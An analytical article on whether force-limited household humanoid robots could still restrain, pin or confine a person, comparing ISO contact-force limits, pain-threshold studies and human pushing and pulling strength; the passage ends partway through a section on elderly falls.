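# Whether a force-limited robot can still restrain, pin or confine a person

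## The promise that a person could overpower a household robot

A force-limited robot is designed or controlled to keep the force and pressure of its contact with a person below set values, in order to prevent injury. Engineers built such limits into factory arms that share a workspace with people, and the same idea is now relevant to household robots. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, promised more than injury prevention at the company's AI Day presentation in August 2021. He said Tesla would build a humanoid robot for dangerous, repetitive or boring work, and would design it so that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it", as Mihalascu reported in *Tesla Bot Prototype Coming In 2022 To Rid Us Of Boring Work* (2021).

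No such robot existed yet, and a performer in a bodysuit stood in for it on stage. The slides gave a target height of 5 feet 8 inches (1.73 m), a weight of 125 lb (57 kg) and a top speed of 5 mph (8 km/h). The robot would also carry 45 lb (20 kg) and lift 150 lb (68 kg), according to *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet* (Morris, 2021). Musk tied the running half of his promise to the speed figure. *Human in Robot Costume Actually Good Metaphor* (Southwell, 2021) gives a fuller quotation, in which he said that anyone who could run faster than 5 mph would be fine. He gave no figure to support the claim that a person could overpower the robot, and the lifting target raises doubt about it, since many adults weigh 150 lb or less. The two claims can both be true, because a limp load is easier to lift than a person who fights back, but the targets alone don't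 show who would win.

### Why weakness looks like a safeguard

Musk did not spell out an argument, but one is easy to reconstruct. To control someone physically, a machine has to overcome whatever force that person can exert against it, so a machine whose motors are too weak to do that cannot control the person. This holds whatever the software does, whether the cause is a programming error, a hostile intruder, or an AI model that has acquired goals its developers never intended.

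The promise is attractive because it does not depend on software. An owner who is stronger than the robot would not need to know anything about the model that controls it, just as a small engine keeps a moped below 100 mph no matter who rides it. Musk's wording suggests this reading, since he placed the safeguard "at a mechanical level, at a physical level".

The word "control" is a problem because it can mean winning a struggle with a robot, coming away unhurt, or being able to leave the room, and none of these guarantees the others. An adult can overpower a house cat and still end up bleeding. A locked bathroom door can confine a person without injuring him. Nobody can overpower a parked car, but anyone can walk around it.

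A robot could be weaker than its owner and gentle in every touch, and the owner might still be unable to get out. The robot's weakness concerns who would win a struggle, and limits on contact force concern injury. Whether a person can leave also depends on things such as how much the robot weighs, where it stands, what it braces against and whether there is a second door. Motor strength affects some of these but hardly matters to others.

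Musk's "you" refers to a person who can jog, but a household may include a toddler or a grandmother with a walking frame. Either of them may be unable to move a robot that a fit adult could shove aside.

### Restrain, pin and confine

Three words need fixed meanings, because the physics differs from one to the next.

To *restrain* a person is to hold a limb or the whole body so that it cannot move. Suppose a robot helps an elderly man out of his armchair, and its fingers stay closed around his forearm when he decides to sit down again. The robot restrains him for as long as he cannot pull his arm free.

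To *pin* a person is to hold them against a floor, a wall or a piece of furniture. A robot that topples across the legs of a woman on a sofa and stays down pins her, because the sofa stops her from moving away from the robot's weight. Toppling is a realistic possibility. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the home robot NEO nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial.

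To *confine* a person is to keep them inside a space, with or without contact. A robot that stands in the kitchen doorway and does not move aside confines the person cooking there if the doorway is the only way out. The robot exerts no force on them until they try to push past.

None of these words implies intent. A robot could hold someone because of a fault, a badly judged instruction such as "don't let him go out in the cold", or the actions of a human operator. The American company 1X, which makes NEO, sells remote operation as a feature that lets an employee in a virtual-reality headset guide the robot through chores it has not learned. SMARTmania reports that the owner has to schedule each session and admit the employee by voice or phone, and that lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is operating it. The owner can also control the robot from anywhere in the world,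 so a family member in another city could use it to keep someone in the kitchen. The argument from weakness, if it worked, would cover that case too, because the motors are equally strong whoever gives the commands.

The *escape force* of a hold or obstacle is the smallest force a person must exert to get free of it. Musk's promise amounts to a claim that the person can always exert this force.

### The robots on the market

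The table compares Tesla's 2021 targets with the specifications of three other humanoids that makers offer or plan to offer for homes or general use. The specifications for NEO come from 1X's order page, *NEO*, and those for Figure 03 come from the product page of its maker, the Californian company Figure. The G1's mass and arm load come from the current product page of its Hangzhou-based maker, Unitree. That page lists no speed, so the speed comes from Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025).

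| Robot | Mass | Lifting capacity | Speed | On sale at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | 30 kg | lift 70 kg, carry 25 kg, arm payload 8 kg | walk 1.4 m/s, run 6.2 m/s | Orders open with a deposit |
| Figure 03 | 61 kg | payload 20 kg | 1.2 m/s | No price or order option |
| Tesla Optimus (2021 targets) | 57 kg | lift 68 kg, carry 20 kg | 2.2 m/s | No |
| Unitree G1 | about 35 kg | about 2 kg per arm (3 kg in the EDU version) | 2 m/s | Yes, from $13,500 before tax and shipping |

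The figures in the Optimus row are old because Tesla deliberately held back the specifications of the current version, according to Basenor's *Tesla Optimus V3 Reveal Set for Late July* (2026), a vendor's blog post that relays a Tesla-watching account. The promise that a person could overpower the robot dates from the 2021 slides, which the production robot need not match.

Only the G1 is clearly on sale. Unitree's founder says the company has made 10,000 to 20,000 of them since May 2024, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. The article also reports that PrimeBOT, a Chinese rival, began delivering cheaper personal robots in seven Chinese cities on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). Chinese producers accounted for more than 97 percent of humanoid shipments in the first half of the year, by one market research firm's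 count. The first robots most people meet may therefore come from companies that never made Musk's promise.

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription. 1X is producing robots at its Californian factory and has announced that US deliveries will start in 2026, but Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cautioned in October that the delivery schedule was a company plan, not proof of widespread home use. Figure has tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes and says they completed 56 percent of the household tasks. Tesla has started early production of Optimus, but Musk expects to deliver to outside customers only around the end of 2027, starting with industrial users, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

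NEO's specified running speed is 6.2 m/s, nearly three times the pace that Musk offered as reassurance and faster than many adults can run. At that speed it would cover 100 metres in about 16 seconds. In the press trial, however, NEO needed more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator, even with a human operator in control. Still, the specification shows that "you can run away from it" reflects a design choice that one company made in one year. Inside a flat, speed hardly matters, because the robot may already be nearer to the door than the person is.

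It is hard to judge from lifting figures whether a robot is weaker than its owner. A one-kilogram mass weighs about 10 newtons, the unit of force, so NEO's arm payload of 8 kg corresponds to about 80 newtons and its full lift of 70 kg to nearly 700. NEO looks weaker than its owner by the first figure, but possibly not by the second. Which figure applies depends on posture, because a load far from the shoulder has more leverage on the joint than the same load close to the chest. Unitree warns that the G1's maximum arm load varies greatly with how far the arm extends.

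A robot can also push with its legs. The basic G1 has the mass of a child of ten or eleven and can lift only about 2 kg with an arm, which takes about 20 newtons, but its strongest joint, the knee, delivers up to 90 newton-metres of torque. Unitree gives a combined length of 0.6 m for the thigh and calf. Assuming the calf is half of that, the foot could press with around 300 newtons, fifteen times the arm's force, provided the rest of the robot stayed in place.

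### Whether these robots are force-limited

1X, Figure and Unitree list no maximum contact force in these specifications, and Tesla's 2021 slides gave none either. Some of these robots may well have such a limit in their control software.

NEO comes closest to the promise that a person could overpower a household robot. 1X describes a soft body of polymer lattice, joints without pinch points and low-inertia tendon drives, which put little moving mass behind a blow. It also gives a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car crash testing. To compute it, engineers take the average acceleration of the head over a short interval, in multiples of gravity, raise it to the power 2.5 and multiply by the length of the interval in seconds. The score is the highest value for any interval. The criterion is a sensible test for a swinging arm but measures almost nothing about a hold,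 because a head that is not accelerating scores zero, even if a robot lies across the person's chest for an hour.

1X's claim of 95 percent "backdrivability" is more relevant to restraint. A backdrivable joint turns when someone pushes it, so a person could bend the robot's arm away. 1X does not explain what the percentage measures. Even a joint that turns easily when its motor is idle can resist when the controller commands it to.

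Unitree takes the opposite approach, calling the G1 extremely powerful and asking users to keep a sufficient distance between the robot and people. Relying on distance gives no assurance about what happens once the robot and a person touch.

A lawsuit has raised public doubts about how much force this class of robot can exert. Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure, sued the company in federal court in the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure wrongfully dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). According to Futurism, which cites CNBC, those executives included the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, and the dismissal followed within days. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that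 struck a refrigerator, gashed its steel door and narrowly missed an employee. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*.

The suit's allegation about test results concerns impact tests on the F.02, the model before Figure 03, in which the robot reportedly produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The peak force of a blow lasts for milliseconds and depends mostly on the arm's speed, the mass moving with it and the hardness of the surfaces. A hold depends on how much force the joints can sustain. A fast arm can therefore break bone and still be too weak to hold a wrist. Even if the allegation is true, it would show that the F.02 had no effective limit on contact force in those tests,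 but not that it could restrain anyone.

The question of restraint is not very interesting without a working force limit, because a strong enough machine can hold a person, as any industrial press can. To test the 2021 promise under the conditions most favorable to it, the discussion below assumes that the limit works on every part of the robot for as long as contact lasts, and that no contact exceeds the published values for the part of the body touched.

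## What the contact force limits measure and what they leave out

The published limits come from factory safety. In 2016 ISO, the international standards body, issued ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It describes four ways to share the space. A worker may guide the robot by hand, the robot may stop when someone enters its area, it may slow down as someone approaches, or it may keep moving and occasionally touch people. The last mode, *power and force limiting*, permits contact as long as force and pressure stay below the limits for the body part touched.

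DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how designers keep a robot within the limits. Active measures include torque sensors in the joints, touch-sensitive covers and speed caps, while passive measures include padding and rounded edges. The tool and the workpiece also matter, because sheet metal carried by a soft arm can still cut someone.

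The 2016 contact limits are still current. ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots in 2025, and Annex M of the second part, ISO 10218-2:2025, includes the limits unchanged, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The revision also stopped calling robots themselves "collaborative" and now uses the term only for applications, meaning a particular robot with a particular tool doing a particular job. This definition is an awkward fit for a household humanoid, which may fold towels and carry a kitchen knife on the same day.

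Neither part of the standard applies to a household robot, so its maker can ignore the limits without breaching either. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots and consumer products for household use. The second part (ISO, 2025) excludes any place where the public or non-working adults have access. The limits are still useful here for comparison because they give a value for every region of the body.

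### Brief and lasting contact

The limits depend on the kind of contact. *Transient contact* is a brief knock from which the body part can recoil, as when a robot arm bumps a worker's shoulder. *Quasi-static contact* is lasting contact in which the robot traps or presses a body part, as when a gripper pushes a hand down onto a workbench. Any hold that restrains a person is lasting contact, so the quasi-static limits apply. The pressure limits vary within a body region because researchers tested several points in most regions. DGUV lists the quasi-static limits as follows:

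| Body region | Force limit (N) | Pressure limit (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 210–220 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190–300 |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 190–220 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 180–190 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 |
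| Thigh and knee | 220 | 220–250 |

The limit values double for transient contact, except on the skull and face, where they stay the same. DGUV wants designers to prevent all contact with the head and to confine any unavoidable clamping to the arms and hands.

The limits allow substantial loads, equal to the weight of about 6.6 kg on the face, 16 kg on the forearm and 22 kg on the thigh. NEO's arm payload, about 80 N, is below every force limit in the table except the one for the face. If payload were a fair guide to how hard the arm can push, the arm could press on most of the body at full force and still comply with the limits.

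A contact has to satisfy both the pressure limit, *p*, and the force limit, *F*. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, show how the two combine. The permitted force is *p* × *A*, where *A* is the contact area, until it reaches *F* at *A* = *F*/*p*. For larger areas it stays at *F*. For the forearm muscle, the change comes at 160 N divided by 180 N/cm², or about 0.9 cm², roughly the size of a fingernail. A padded robot hand around a forearm covers far more skin than that, so unless the pressure is very uneven, the 160 N force limit restricts its grip.

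To check compliance, testers let the robot press on a measuring device that imitates the body with a spring and, for some regions, a soft pad. DGUV's spring for the abdomen has a stiffness of 10 N per millimetre, and the one for the forehead is fifteen times as stiff. The testers compare the sustained force with the quasi-static limit and any initial peak with the transient limit. They must also switch off or ignore any force or speed limit that is not a dedicated safety function, so a cap that exists only in a household robot's ordinary control software would not count.

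### From a force limit to a speed limit

Engineers usually turn the force limits into limits on speed, because a robot can control its speed before it touches anyone. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, *m*<sub>R</sub> and *m*<sub>H</sub>, with a spring of stiffness *k* between them to represent soft tissue. The robot arrives at speed *v*, and the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment it has stored an energy of ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub>/(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>). A spring that pushes back with force *F* holds an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

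*v*<sub>max</sub> = *F*<sub>max</sub> / √(*μk*)

If a wall or table stops the body part from recoiling, *m*<sub>H</sub> is effectively infinite and *μ* rises to the robot's mass, which lowers the permitted speed.

This calculation covers only the initial impact. If a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg closes on a trapped hand at one centimetre per second, the impact force peaks at about 9 N, using DGUV's stiffness value for the hand of 75 N per millimetre. The motors can then raise the force to the most they can produce, so a robot that meets the speed limit can still squeeze too hard. The lasting force therefore needs a separate check.

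### Two definitions of quasi-static contact

The specification is unclear about which contacts count as quasi-static. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found two sets of definitions in it. The first, near the beginning, considers only whether the body part can recoil, and classes contact as transient if it can and quasi-static if it cannot. The second, some pages later, adds duration, so that quasi-static contact must trap the body part *and* last for an extended time, while transient contact must be short and leave the body part free to recoil. The later definitions do not clearly cover a brief blow to a trapped hand or a long push against a person who is free to step back.

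Kirschner and colleagues tested the first case on four commercial robot arms. For a Franka Emika arm, the formula allowed 1.29 m/s if they used the mass of a free hand, but only 0.40 m/s if they treated the hand as immovable. They did not run the test at the faster speed because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N their measuring device could take. Even the speed calculated for an immovable hand was sometimes too fast. A Techman arm moving at that speed produced 427 N in one position, against a transient limit of 280 N. They concluded that integrators should measure such forces instead of calculating them. They also proposed separate terms for whether the body part can move ("constrained" or "unconstrained") and for the phase of the contact ("dynamic" or "quasi-static").

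The second case is closer to restraint. Suppose a robot leans on a woman's chest and walks her slowly backwards, away from the front door. She can step back, so she is not trapped, and on the first definition the contact is transient and the robot may use 280 N. A tester who goes by duration would allow 140 N. Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, summarise the specification as treating a slow push against a free person as low risk. That is reasonable for injury, because she can relieve the pressure by stepping back, but it overlooks confinement, because stepping back keeps her in the house.

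People still explain the distinction between transient and quasi-static contact in two ways. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says in its explanation of the 2025 standard that the test is whether the person can evade the robot. Zanella and colleagues describe transient contact as lasting less than half a second. For judging restraint, the sensible choice is to apply the quasi-static values to any lasting contact, whether or not the person has room to retreat.

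### Where the numbers come from

The pressure limits are pain thresholds. DGUV commissioned the University Medical Center in Mainz to test 100 volunteers at 29 points on the body. The researchers pressed a small, angular plunger against each point and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, the value that three quarters of them do not exceed. The limit therefore does not guarantee against pain, since most of the volunteers had already begun to feel it by the time the pressure reached that value.

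According to DGUV, its research institute set the force limits after reviewing 180 published sources, choosing values at which any injury stays below grade 1, the lowest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* gives swelling or a small bruise as examples of where injury begins. Based on experience, DGUV considered the force values conservative enough, but it announced further research on them.

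Zanella and colleagues describe the force values differently. They say researchers typically determine the pressure a body part can take, and the tabulated force is this pressure multiplied by a nominal contact area of no more than 1 cm². By their account, an engineer who knows that the real contact area is larger may raise the force limit in proportion.

The difference matters a great deal for a hold. If a robot's fingers touch 5 cm² of forearm, Zanella and colleagues' rule would permit about 900 N, whereas DGUV's table limits the force to 160 N. The table supports DGUV. Dividing each force limit by the matching pressure limit gives areas from about 0.5 cm² for a fingertip to 1.3 cm² for the shoulder joint, so no single nominal area produces the published figures, and some of the implied areas exceed 1 cm². DGUV also knows first-hand how its own institute arrived at the values. Finally,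 DGUV gives a good reason for a separate force limit, because a large, soft pad can spread the pressure until it is harmless to the skin and still overload the deeper tissue.

### The Fraunhofer pain study

The force limits came from the literature, so DGUV also paid for direct measurements. In project FP430 and the studies leading up to it, researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg worked with doctors at the city's university. Behrens and Pliske report about 29,000 individual results from tests on some 110 volunteers in five groups between 2015 and 2019.

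To test lasting contact, a supervisor turned a hand crank that pressed a rod against one point on the volunteer's body. Straps and cushions kept the body part still. The volunteer held a switch and pushed it at the first slight pain, which made the rod spring back. Volunteers wore a sleep mask and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not see or hear the load coming and tense their muscles. The researchers used a foam-covered head to find force thresholds and a small aluminium one with rounded edges to find pressure thresholds. They did not test the neck muscle because the doctors feared that pressure on nearby nerves could make a volunteer faint and fall.

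In ten of the twelve body regions, pain began well below the force that the standard permits. Behrens and Pliske, who also used the third quartile, found a threshold of 60 N for the abdomen, where the standard allows 110 N, and about 100 N for the forearm muscle, where it allows 160 N. The threshold at the shoulder joint was 70 N, a third of the permitted 210 N. Only the lower leg and most points on the hand tolerated at least the permitted force.

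The two sets of force values can differ without necessarily contradicting each other, because DGUV's figures mark the onset of injury and a squeeze can hurt without injuring. But the difference does mean that a robot holding someone's forearm at the permitted 160 N would probably cause pain.

The pressure results conflict more directly with the earlier study. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz tests on a control group of eleven people, with the same type of apparatus, and obtained much lower pressures: 60 N/cm² for the forearm muscle, against 180 in the standard, and 70 for the palm, against 260. The forces in the two studies agreed far better, which suggests that the teams differed more in how they measured or analysed pressure than in how much their volunteers could bear. Eleven people is a small group, but Behrens and Pliske cite a South Korean study with similar results. They strongly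 recommended the lower values for future standards. DGUV says the results went to the standards committees, but the 2025 edition still has the old values.

Pain may also be a poor warning of injury. Behrens and Elkmann report that in the Fraunhofer impact tests, which included a small pilot study of injury, pain thresholds were *higher* than injury thresholds, and that magnetic resonance imaging revealed damage that visual examination had missed. They labelled their data preliminary, and the injury tests involved only impacts, so the results are weak evidence about a steady hold. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a pain threshold is always more cautious than an injury threshold.

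### A stricter draft for all machinery

A separate ISO committee has drafted much lower limits. *Safety of machinery* (ISO/DTR 21260), a 2025 draft technical report, covers contact between people and moving machine parts in general. It allows a lasting force of 22 N, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, for contact that may happen any number of times, and 43 N for contact that happens to the same person no more than once a day. These limits apply to the whole body up to the shoulders, and designers are to prevent any contact higher up. For a forearm, the robot standard permits nearly four times the 43 N limit and seven times the 22 N limit.

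In this draft, the force limits do look like a pressure multiplied by an area. The draft gives pressure limits of 28 and 54 N/cm² and a minimum contact area of 0.8 cm², which multiply to 22.4 and 43.2 N. Zanella and colleagues' account of the robot standard would fit this draft well.

A flat cap of 43 N would rule out any machine that lifts people, such as a robot that moves a patient from bed to wheelchair. The draft therefore exempts lifting from the cap and covers contact "to lift or move a person" in a separate clause. That clause permits whatever force the lift or movement requires and allows the machine to apply it gradually. The draft groups such contact with sliding, which it limits by shear stress, the force per area that drags along the skin. The limit is 5 N/cm² for a single slide and half that for sliding that continues beyond 30 minutes.

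The exemption is reasonable for care, but a robot needs roughly the same force to carry a man to bed whether or not he wants to go, and more if he struggles. A limit of "whatever the movement requires" therefore permits restraint as well as care.

The draft has no official standing yet. The vote on it closed on 18 September 2025, and a day later it was apparently on its way to publication, according to Certifico's *ISO/TR 21260* (2025). On 6 October, however, ISO referred it back to the committee, and ISO's catalogue still lists it as unpublished. CEN, the European standards body, had already abandoned a 2018 version that was meant to be a full standard, according to its entry for *prEN ISO 21260* (2020). The low values are best read as evidence that experts on machine safety disagree about how hard a machine may press on a person.

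### What the limits leave out

The limits apply to one contact at a time. Under the draft for general machinery, designers repeat the assessment "for each contact", and DGUV has testers measure selected contact situations separately. Neither procedure adds up the forces. A robot may press on both of a person's forearms at once with 160 N each, and the table does not rule out leaning on the thigh as well. Each limit can protect against a local bruise while the combined forces still hold the person in place.

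The values also do not change with the duration of contact. The permitted force on the chest is 140 N whether it lasts a second or an hour. The experiments could not have shown whether an hour at that force is safe, because the load was removed as soon as the volunteer felt pain. Pressure that people tolerate briefly can damage tissue over hours. In the draft for machinery, the shear limits for sliding contact do fall as the sliding continues.

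Children and frail people are missing from the data. The Fraunhofer researchers turned away anyone above working age, and doctors then screened out volunteers whose health might put them at risk or distort the results. The Mainz volunteers were also healthy adults, according to Zanella and colleagues, and the draft for machinery concentrates on adults. Even among the healthy volunteers in Magdeburg, the force at which pain began on the forearm muscle ranged from 20 to 325 N. Behrens and Elkmann found that thresholds varied significantly with sex and moderately with bodily characteristics such as age. No one can tell from these data how much force an eighty-year-old with brittle bones can bear. The table's limits also make no sense for a small child. A two-year-old with a mass of 12 kg weighs about 118 N, which is less than the permitted force on the chest.

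No value in the table concerns a person's ability to leave, so the robot in the kitchen doorway meets them all. DGUV separately requires that a trapped worker always have some means of getting free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes, but a robot can meet every value in the table without providing one.

The hardest omission to resolve concerns force that the person creates. If a robot's padded fingers close loosely around a man's wrist and its joints lock, there is almost no force at first. If he then pulls with 250 N, his wrist presses against the fingers with 250 N, far above the limit of 160 N, although the robot has not moved. Zanella and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a person runs into a stationary robot, and ask what the robot could do to remain "safe". DGUV's test procedure does not cover the wrist example, because its measuring device stays fixed in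 place and never pulls.

The limit can be read in two ways in such a case. If it covers only the force that the robot's motors produce, a robot with locked joints still complies, and its hold is as strong as those joints. If it covers any force on the body, whatever the cause, the robot has to give way before the force on the wrist exceeds 160 N. A man held only by the wrist, with nothing else in the way, can then get free if he can pull with more than 160 N. The assumption that no contact ever exceeds the published values implies this second reading, which is more favorable to Musk's promise.

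## How hard a person can push, pull and twist free

A man standing normally may be unable to pull his wrist free even from a robot that gives way at 160 N. In one experiment, young men standing with their feet side by side pulled with an average force of 108 N. In another, men with a wall behind them pushed with an average force of nearly 1,300 N. A figure for human strength is therefore of little use without a description of how the person stood, sat or lay.

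Nearly all the measurements below are *isometric*, meaning that the volunteer pushed or pulled as hard as possible on something that did not move.

### Pushing from a brace

*Muscular Strength of Women and Men* (1976), a US Air Force report by Lloyd Laubach of the Aerospace Medical Research Laboratory, gives detailed figures for pushing. He tested 31 women, most of them students, who averaged about 21 years old and 58 kg. He compared them with 45 male students whom K. H. E. Kroemer had already put through the same tests. Each volunteer pushed a panel steadily for five seconds, and the score was the average force over the second, third and fourth seconds.

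With their feet against a footrest, the women averaged 234 N when pushing forward with both hands, and the men averaged 624 N. The two groups hardly overlapped, since a woman at the 95th percentile reached 351 N and a man at the 5th percentile reached 382 N. Pushing sideways with the shoulder produced more force, at 381 N for women and 854 N for men. A wall behind the volunteer helped most, raising the two-handed push to 550 N for women and 1,284 N for men. Even with one hand, women with a wall behind them averaged 245 N and men 521 N.

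### Pulling and pushing without a brace

A person trying to leave a room may have nothing to brace against. Das and Wang, in *Isometric Pull-Push Strengths in Workspace*, tested eight men and eight women, aged 20 to 39, under conditions closer to this. The volunteers pushed and pulled with one arm while standing with their feet about shoulder width apart. They could not lean on anything or use the other arm for support, and they could bend forward only about 15 degrees.

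The men pulled with 108 N on average and the women with 66 N when the handle was straight ahead at elbow height and the elbow was bent. With the arm straight, the averages fell to 99 N and 65 N, and they fell further to 83 N and 58 N when the volunteers also leaned forward to reach the handle. Pushing with a straight arm was weaker still; men managed 78 N and women 48 N.

Sitting down nearly doubled the men's pull, to 199 N with the elbow bent, and raised the women's to 107 N. Earlier research had mostly found that people were stronger standing, and Das and Wang suggest that their volunteers pulled harder when seated because they were more stable.

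Older Scandinavian surveys collected in Laubach's report give much higher averages for a horizontal pull, at 245 and 287 N for women and 403 and 456 N for men. Support for the body probably explains much of the gap, but the test methods also differed. Even for a simple action like bending the elbow, Laubach's figures for men average 561 N, compared with 295 N in one of these surveys. A strength value from a single study could easily be wrong by a factor of two for a different handle, strap or stance.

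All of these tests measured steady force, but a person trying to escape will jerk. Suppose a 60 kg woman throws herself backwards at half a metre per second and her taut arm stops her in a tenth of a second. The average force on the robot's hand is 60 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 300 N, several times what she could sustain. The robot's hand moves only about 2.5 cm in that time, so the jerk frees her only if the grip opens within that distance.

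### Balance, friction and leverage

Simple mechanics accounts for the low figures. When a man pulls on a handle, the handle pulls him forward and tends to tip him over his toes. His weight *W* resists this if it acts some distance *d* behind the toes. With the handle at height *h*, the largest pull he can balance is

*F* = *W* × *d* / *h*

The men in the experiment weighed about 765 N on average, and their elbows were 1.12 m above the floor. Their pull of 108 N implies a *d* of about 16 cm, which is roughly how far someone can shift his weight back from his toes with his feet side by side. If he puts one foot well forward and leans back, so that *d* becomes 45 cm, the formula gives a maximum of 307 N. He can also pull harder by crouching, because a force applied lower down has less leverage to tip him.

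Measurements support the advice to move a foot. Das and Wang cite research in which people who had to keep their feet in place exerted 30 to 50 percent less force than people who could shift one foot to brace themselves. If the same held for their own male volunteers, being able to shift a foot would raise the average pull from 108 N to between 155 and 217 N, which is close to or above the 160 N an average young man needs.

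Friction sets a second limit. A person who pushes horizontally slides once the force exceeds the weight on their feet multiplied by the coefficient of friction, *μ*. A 60 kg woman weighs 589 N. In rubber-soled shoes, with an assumed *μ* of 0.6, she can push with up to 353 N before she slips. In socks on a polished floor, with *μ* at 0.2, she slips at 118 N however strong she is, though bare feet might raise that limit. Laubach's average woman managed twice that force against a footrest.

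A wall at a person's back removes both limits on pushing force. Without it, a 75 kg man would need a friction coefficient of about 1.7 to push with the men's average of 1,284 N, far more than ordinary shoes provide. Someone with their back against a wall cannot retreat, but can push much harder than in the middle of the room.

The farther from the shoulder a robot holds a person's outstretched arm, the less force the person can apply sideways. Assume a man's shoulder can produce a sideways turning force, or torque, of 40 newton-metres. If the robot holds his wrist, 60 cm from the shoulder, he can press sideways against it with 40 / 0.6 = 67 N. If it holds him just above the elbow, 30 cm from the shoulder, he can press with 133 N. Pulling straight back along the arm avoids most of this loss, as the small difference between bent and straight arms in the experiment shows.

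### Legs, forearms and pushing upward

Legs are much stronger than arms. In two surveys that Laubach collected, women straightened one leg with average forces of 1,252 and 2,099 N, and men with 1,985 and 2,884 N. The women's averages were 63 and 73 percent of the men's, a smaller gap than in the two-handed push from a footrest, where the figure was 38 percent.

To use that strength, a person needs something solid behind the hips. Someone sitting on a smooth floor who pushes a robot away with both feet will slide backwards long before their legs reach their limit. If they are lying on their back under the robot, the floor braces them and they can push up very hard with their legs. But they must first get their knees up between the robot and their chest, which they can't do if the robot is lying across their thighs.

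A person whose legs are trapped has to push with their arms. In another pair of the collected surveys, women pushed upward with an average of 135 N and men with 232 N. The report includes no pushes by people lying down, so applying these values to a person on the floor is an assumption. They may be too low, since the floor steadies the shoulders, or too high if the robot also presses on the upper arms.

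A person can also try to escape a grip by twisting the forearm. In the survey with the lower results of two, women turned a handle palm-down with an average torque of 6.5 newton-metres and men with 13.9. For a cylindrical wrist with a radius of 3 cm, those torques would correspond to forces of about 217 and 463 N along the skin. Even the women's figure is more than three times their average unbraced pull, and twisting requires neither good footing nor body weight. Twisting can still fail if the robot's fingers are slippery enough for the wrist to turn inside them without forcing them open.

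### How many people fall below 100, 150 and 200 N

The table gives rough estimates of how many people could not reach a given force. They are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming that strength follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Test | Group | Below 100 N | Below 150 N | Below 200 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-handed push, feet braced | Women | 3% | 12% | 31% |
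| | Men | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| One-handed push, wall behind | Women | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| | Men | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |
| One-arm pull, seated | Women | 45% | 79% | 96% |
| | Men | 3% | 17% | 51% |
| One-arm pull, standing unbraced | Women | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| | Men | 25% | over 99% | over 99% |

The percentages for the pulls come from only eight men and eight women, so they are rough. A few very strong women also skewed the women's scores for the two-handed push, so the bell curve fits them poorly. Still, these problems can't explain the large difference between the rows. Almost every young woman can push with 100 N when her feet are braced, but hardly any can pull that hard with one arm and no brace.

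### Older people, children and wheelchair users

These volunteers were young and healthy. Grip strength peaks in the thirties and then declines gradually, but pushing and pulling strength may decline at a different rate. Suppose, for illustration, that women over 75 have half the strength of the young women, with half the spread. Their two-handed push from a footrest would average 117 N, with about 31 percent of them below 100 N, 82 percent below 150 N and 99 percent below 200 N. Their one-arm pull without a brace would average 33 N, the weight of a bag holding three litres of milk, and frail women would be weaker than these averages.

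The US National Bureau of Standards measured how hard 556 children aged 2 to 6 in the Washington area could pull, push, twist and squeeze, with at least 50 boys and 50 girls at each age. A child's weight limits an unbraced push, however strong the child is. With *μ* at 0.6 again, a 12 kg toddler starts to slide at 71 N. A child has to weigh about 17 kg to push with 100 N, 25 kg for 150 N and 34 kg for 200 N. Many children don't reach 34 kg until they are ten or eleven.

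The seated figures are a starting point for wheelchair users, but the volunteers sat on a chair that did not move. If a wheelchair's brakes are off, a woman who pushes a robot away rolls backwards, and if she pulls her arm back, she rolls towards the robot. If she and the chair have a combined mass of 90 kg and rolling resistance is 1.5 percent of their weight, the chair starts to move at about 13 N. She can set the brakes or hold a wheel rim, but that occupies a hand. A spinal injury that affects the trunk also makes it harder to lean or sit firmly against a pull. However, someone who propels a wheelchair every day may well have stronger arms than the students did.

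### People who cannot get up from the floor

Some people cannot get up from the floor even when nothing holds them there, and falls are common in old age. *Risk factors for falls among elderly persons living in the community* (1988) followed 336 people aged 75 or over for a year. Of these, 108 (32 percent) fell at least once, and 24 percent of those who fell had serious injuries.

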